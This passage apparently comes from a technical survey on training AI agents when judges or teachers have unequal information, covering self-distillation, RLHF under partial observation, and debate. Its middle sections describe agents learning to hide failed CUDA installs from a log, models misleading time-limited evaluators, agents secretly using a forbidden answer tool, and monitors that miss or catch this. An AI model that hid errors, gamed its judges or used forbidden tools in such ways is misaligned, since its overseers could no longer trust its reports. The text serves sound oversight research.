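| Deliver A | −0.20 | +1.12 |
| Deliver B | −0.20 | +2.51 |

The critic and the teacher have the same hidden information, but the critic's signal encourages asking, while the teacher's discourages it. With this teacher held fixed, self-distillation converges to a policy that asks about 5% of the time and earns 0.52.

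This problem needn't arise in programming or science, where the question usually contains everything needed for the answer. A more capable model could write the corrected program without seeing the error message, so the teacher has more skill than the agent rather than more information about the world. But skill can't reveal a goal that the user hasn't stated. Venkatraman and colleagues warn that even in mathematics, a teacher may favour reasoning that makes sense only to someone who has seen the answer. Self-distillation can also be unstable. Hübotter and colleagues made it more stable by letting the teacher change more slowly than the agent and using a symmetric measure of the difference between them.

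Self-distillation can use feedback on the finished response, which a privileged baseline can't. This matters most when every attempt fails, because an error message can still show what to change when the rewards don't. Hübotter and colleagues used self-distillation to train a model on individual programming problems that it originally had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. The model found solutions in about a third of the attempts that repeated sampling needed.

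### Demonstrations that are too good

Ashok and colleagues compared copying a teacher with using a privileged judge on the same task, working out what a hidden Python function does. The teacher was the untrained model, given the true function in its prompt and told to reason as if it were discovering the answer. They fine-tuned the agent on the teacher's transcripts, with the function removed from the prompts. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the agent on transcripts from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model that had to explore. The table shows the scores of the agents' descriptions on a scale of 1 to 5.

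| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92 | 1.99 |
| Copying a teacher that knows the function | 1.81 | 1.79 |
| Copying GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't | 1.96 | 2.02 |
| Reinforcement learning with a judge that knows the function | 2.04 | 2.13 |

Copying the informed teacher made both agents worse than they were before training. Copying GPT-4o-mini helped slightly, so imitation itself wasn't the problem. The informed teacher rarely made more than three queries and often made only one, because it already knew which inputs would expose the function's behaviour. The agents that copied it made even fewer, averaging 0.13 and 0.57 per function, so they mostly described the function without testing it. The agents trained with the judge averaged 12.5 and 15.3 queries.

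Choudhury and Sodhi found something similar in ALFWorld. An agent fine-tuned on a privileged teacher's own successful games solved 42.5% of new ones, compared with 91.0% after one round of LEAP. It took fewer actions when it succeeded (8.4 against 10.1), but it had seen no failed searches in training and often couldn't recover from one. Correcting the agent's own attempts fixed this in ALFWorld. Ashok and colleagues didn't try such corrections, and they suspect a more fundamental problem, that demonstrating a known answer is a different process from discovering an unknown one. They avoid it by having their judge score only text that the agent wrote without knowing the function.

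## When the judge knows less than the agent

The privileged judges and teachers in the last few sections knew something that the agent didn't. But an assistant that browses the web or runs commands often knows more than its judge. The assistant sees every page and error message, while the person who rates it sees only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) teaches an agent in this situation. RLHF collects people's choices between pairs of episodes, fits a reward to those choices, and trains the agent on that reward.

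### Rewarding what looks good

Write $\tau$ for the full record of an episode and $O(\tau)$ for the part that the person sees. The person has a belief $B$ about what the full record might be, and rates the episode by its expected return under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(\tau))}\big[G(\tau')\big].$$

The person then prefers episode $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(G_{\text{obs}}(\tau_1) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau_2))\big)$, where $\beta$ sets how consistent the choices are. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if they reflected the true return $G$, so with enough data it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, and the agent maximises its apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ instead of its true value $J(\pi)$. This model overstates the person's ability, since real evaluators don't calculate expected values.

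Let $\bar E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the person overestimates the policy's episodes, counting underestimated episodes as zero, and let $\bar E^-(\pi)$ be the average underestimate, counted in the same way. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the truly best policy $\pi^*$:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than $\pi^*$, and the person overestimates it more.
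- **Overjustification:** the policy is worse than $\pi^*$, and the person underestimates it less. The agent gives up real value to make a good impression, like a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done.

Their Theorem 4.5 states that if $\pi^*$ doesn't look best and RLHF picks a policy that isn't truly best, at least one of these failures occurs. The reason is that

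$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

The chosen policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than $\pi^*$, so the difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher overestimate or a lower underestimate than $\pi^*$. The definitions don't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

### A log with a missing error

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics cards. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure subtracts 1 more. The person judging the agent sees only the log. If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the agent either stopped after installing the drivers or hid a failed CUDA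 installation.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and the person thinks the two explanations for a silent log are equally likely. The person then values a silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, while a visible failure is worth −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the person's estimate by 2 but lowers the true value by 1. The table gives average values for this case and for one where CUDA rarely installs and the person is more suspicious.

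| Policy | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent learns to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second, it should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping looks like a hidden failure to the judge. The agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, a behavior called overjustification, because the log then shows that it hid nothing.

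Making the person more suspicious doesn't always solve the problem. Hiding errors looks better to them than installing openly unless they attribute more than five sixths of silent logs to hidden failures. When the chance of success is above zero but below a third, RLHF won't reach the best policy however suspicious the person is.

### Why the two directions differ

A baseline can use information the agent lacks because its contribution to the gradient averages to zero. A judge's errors don't cancel this way, because its scores are the objective. But a judge can lack some information without harming training. The policy gradient depends only on the average reward for each history and action, so a judge with access to everything the agent saw and did can replace the true reward with the average reward over whatever remains unknown. In the ask-or-guess example, a judge that isn't given the user's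 goal but has accurate odds could score every uninformed guess 0.5. Asking would still earn 0.9, so the assistant would learn to ask.

A judge that sees less than the agent has to average over different things the agent may have done, so even accurate odds don't guarantee an accurate rating of each policy. Suppose the agent in the first CUDA case chooses each of the three policies a third of the time, and the person knows this. Two thirds of silent logs come from stopping and one third from hidden failures, so a silent log looks worth −1. The person's average rating of the agent is 2.5, which is correct. But stopping looks worth −1 when it is worth 1, and hiding errors looks worth 5 when it is worth 3, so training still favours hiding errors.

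Lang and colleagues note that a perfectly rational person who knew the agent's policy would judge its overall value correctly. The example shows why the training signal can still be wrong. If hiding errors became common, a person who kept track of the agent's behavior would eventually distrust logs that show no errors, to the point where hiding errors would no longer benefit the agent, but a reward fitted to old ratings wouldn't adjust.

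### Evaluators with too little time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to check a program. They could see the relevant material but didn't have time to examine it all.

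| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. In programming, the reward stood in for evaluators, who averaged 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow.

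Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on the correct answers and the full set of tests. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This is good evidence that the incomplete reward caused most of the problem. But the better reward covered only the final answer, and the reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing.

### Giving the judge the full record

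More recently, *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had a search tool and a forbidden tool that revealed the answers. Ordinary training rewarded only the final answer. The table shows how often agents used the forbidden tool.

| Training | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
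| Reward for the final answer | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Penalties from an untrained monitor | 48.0% | 97.3% | 24.8% |
| Penalties from a trained monitor | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The monitor is a language model that reads the full record of what the agent did. It must quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence and explain how they are connected. A second model checks each accusation. If it confirms the accusation, the agent's reward goes down and the monitor's goes up. At the start of this training, the agents used the forbidden tool almost every time. They stopped using it, and answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without it, compared with 16% to 33% before any training. For the 8-billion-parameter agent, a 3-billion-parameter monitor worked as well as an 8-billion-parameter one.

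The untrained monitor had the same record, so access to the record wasn't enough. The checks on the monitor also mattered. Without a simple text search to confirm that the monitor's quotes were real, the second model approved about half of the flawed accusations, and the agent kept using the forbidden tool.

Li and colleagues write that training for task success drives deception to nearly 100% on all their tasks, but by their own figures, this training lowered Qwen3-8B's deception rate from 69% to 31% in a role-playing task.

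In both studies, the remedy was information that somebody already had, such as an answer key, a set of tests or a record of tool calls. Simulator states and the goals of simulated users are also recorded. Other facts become available only later, and Liang and colleagues use hindsight ratings to try to anticipate them. But nobody can give a judge the answer to an open research question, and a complete record of the agent's work doesn't help a judge who can't tell whether the reasoning in it is correct.

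### Working out what the evaluator believed

If the judge can't have the missing information, the training procedure might still account for what the judge didn't see. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated person whose beliefs they knew exactly. The corrected version found the best policy in three of four small test cases where standard RLHF had failed, though one of those three successes was due to luck.

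It failed in the first CUDA case, where the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so we can infer only an average value for the two from the ratings. A reward can fit the ratings perfectly while greatly overvaluing success with suppressed errors, if it undervalues success without suppression to compensate. More ratings of the same kind can't rule out such a reward. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies this behaviour and defines an interfering action as one that gives the person a less informative signal than another available action would.

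People also don't form beliefs about every detail of an episode, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling people's beliefs about a few important features. In a well-known case, evaluators watching a video thought that a robot hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. With a model of the evaluators' beliefs, the training procedure could attribute their approval to grasping.

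When information is simply missing from view, they propose fitting the reward to a language model's internal representation of what the person saw, then applying that reward to the representation of the full record. This requires that the person sometimes recognises each kind of problem. If the person also misunderstands what is in view, the model has to represent that misunderstanding too, which they call the most speculative part of the proposal. They have not tested it.

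### Questioning agents that have read the text

Another approach is to let the judge learn from agents that know more. In debate, a method proposed in 2018, two agents argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool confirmed which quotes were genuine.

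| What the judge had | Language model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% correct | 60% correct |
| One adviser, assigned the wrong answer half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | 92.5% | not tested |

Khan and colleagues also made the agents more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. This made language model judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. Like the adviser, an agent in RLHF benefits from convincing a judge and has no opponent to point out what it left out.

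In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks with language model judges. Across the tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. When judges lacked the text, debate also made all but the weakest more accurate than answering without help, but every judge did best when given the text. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all. Much of debate's early success may therefore have come from quotes that supplied the missing text, which don't help a judge who has the text but can't follow the argument.

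Unlike those two studies, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained agents on the judge's decisions, with a language model as the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge, a rebuttal turn recovered nearly all of the accuracy the agent lost. The judge was still easy to sway, and the agent giving the rebuttal began using bold type, capital letters and accusations against its opponent.

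A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), tested judges on each topic before and after the debate to separate what they learned from what they already knew. People corrected their judgments, but weaker models didn't. Experiments that use weak language models in place of people may therefore underestimate how much debate can help a human judge.
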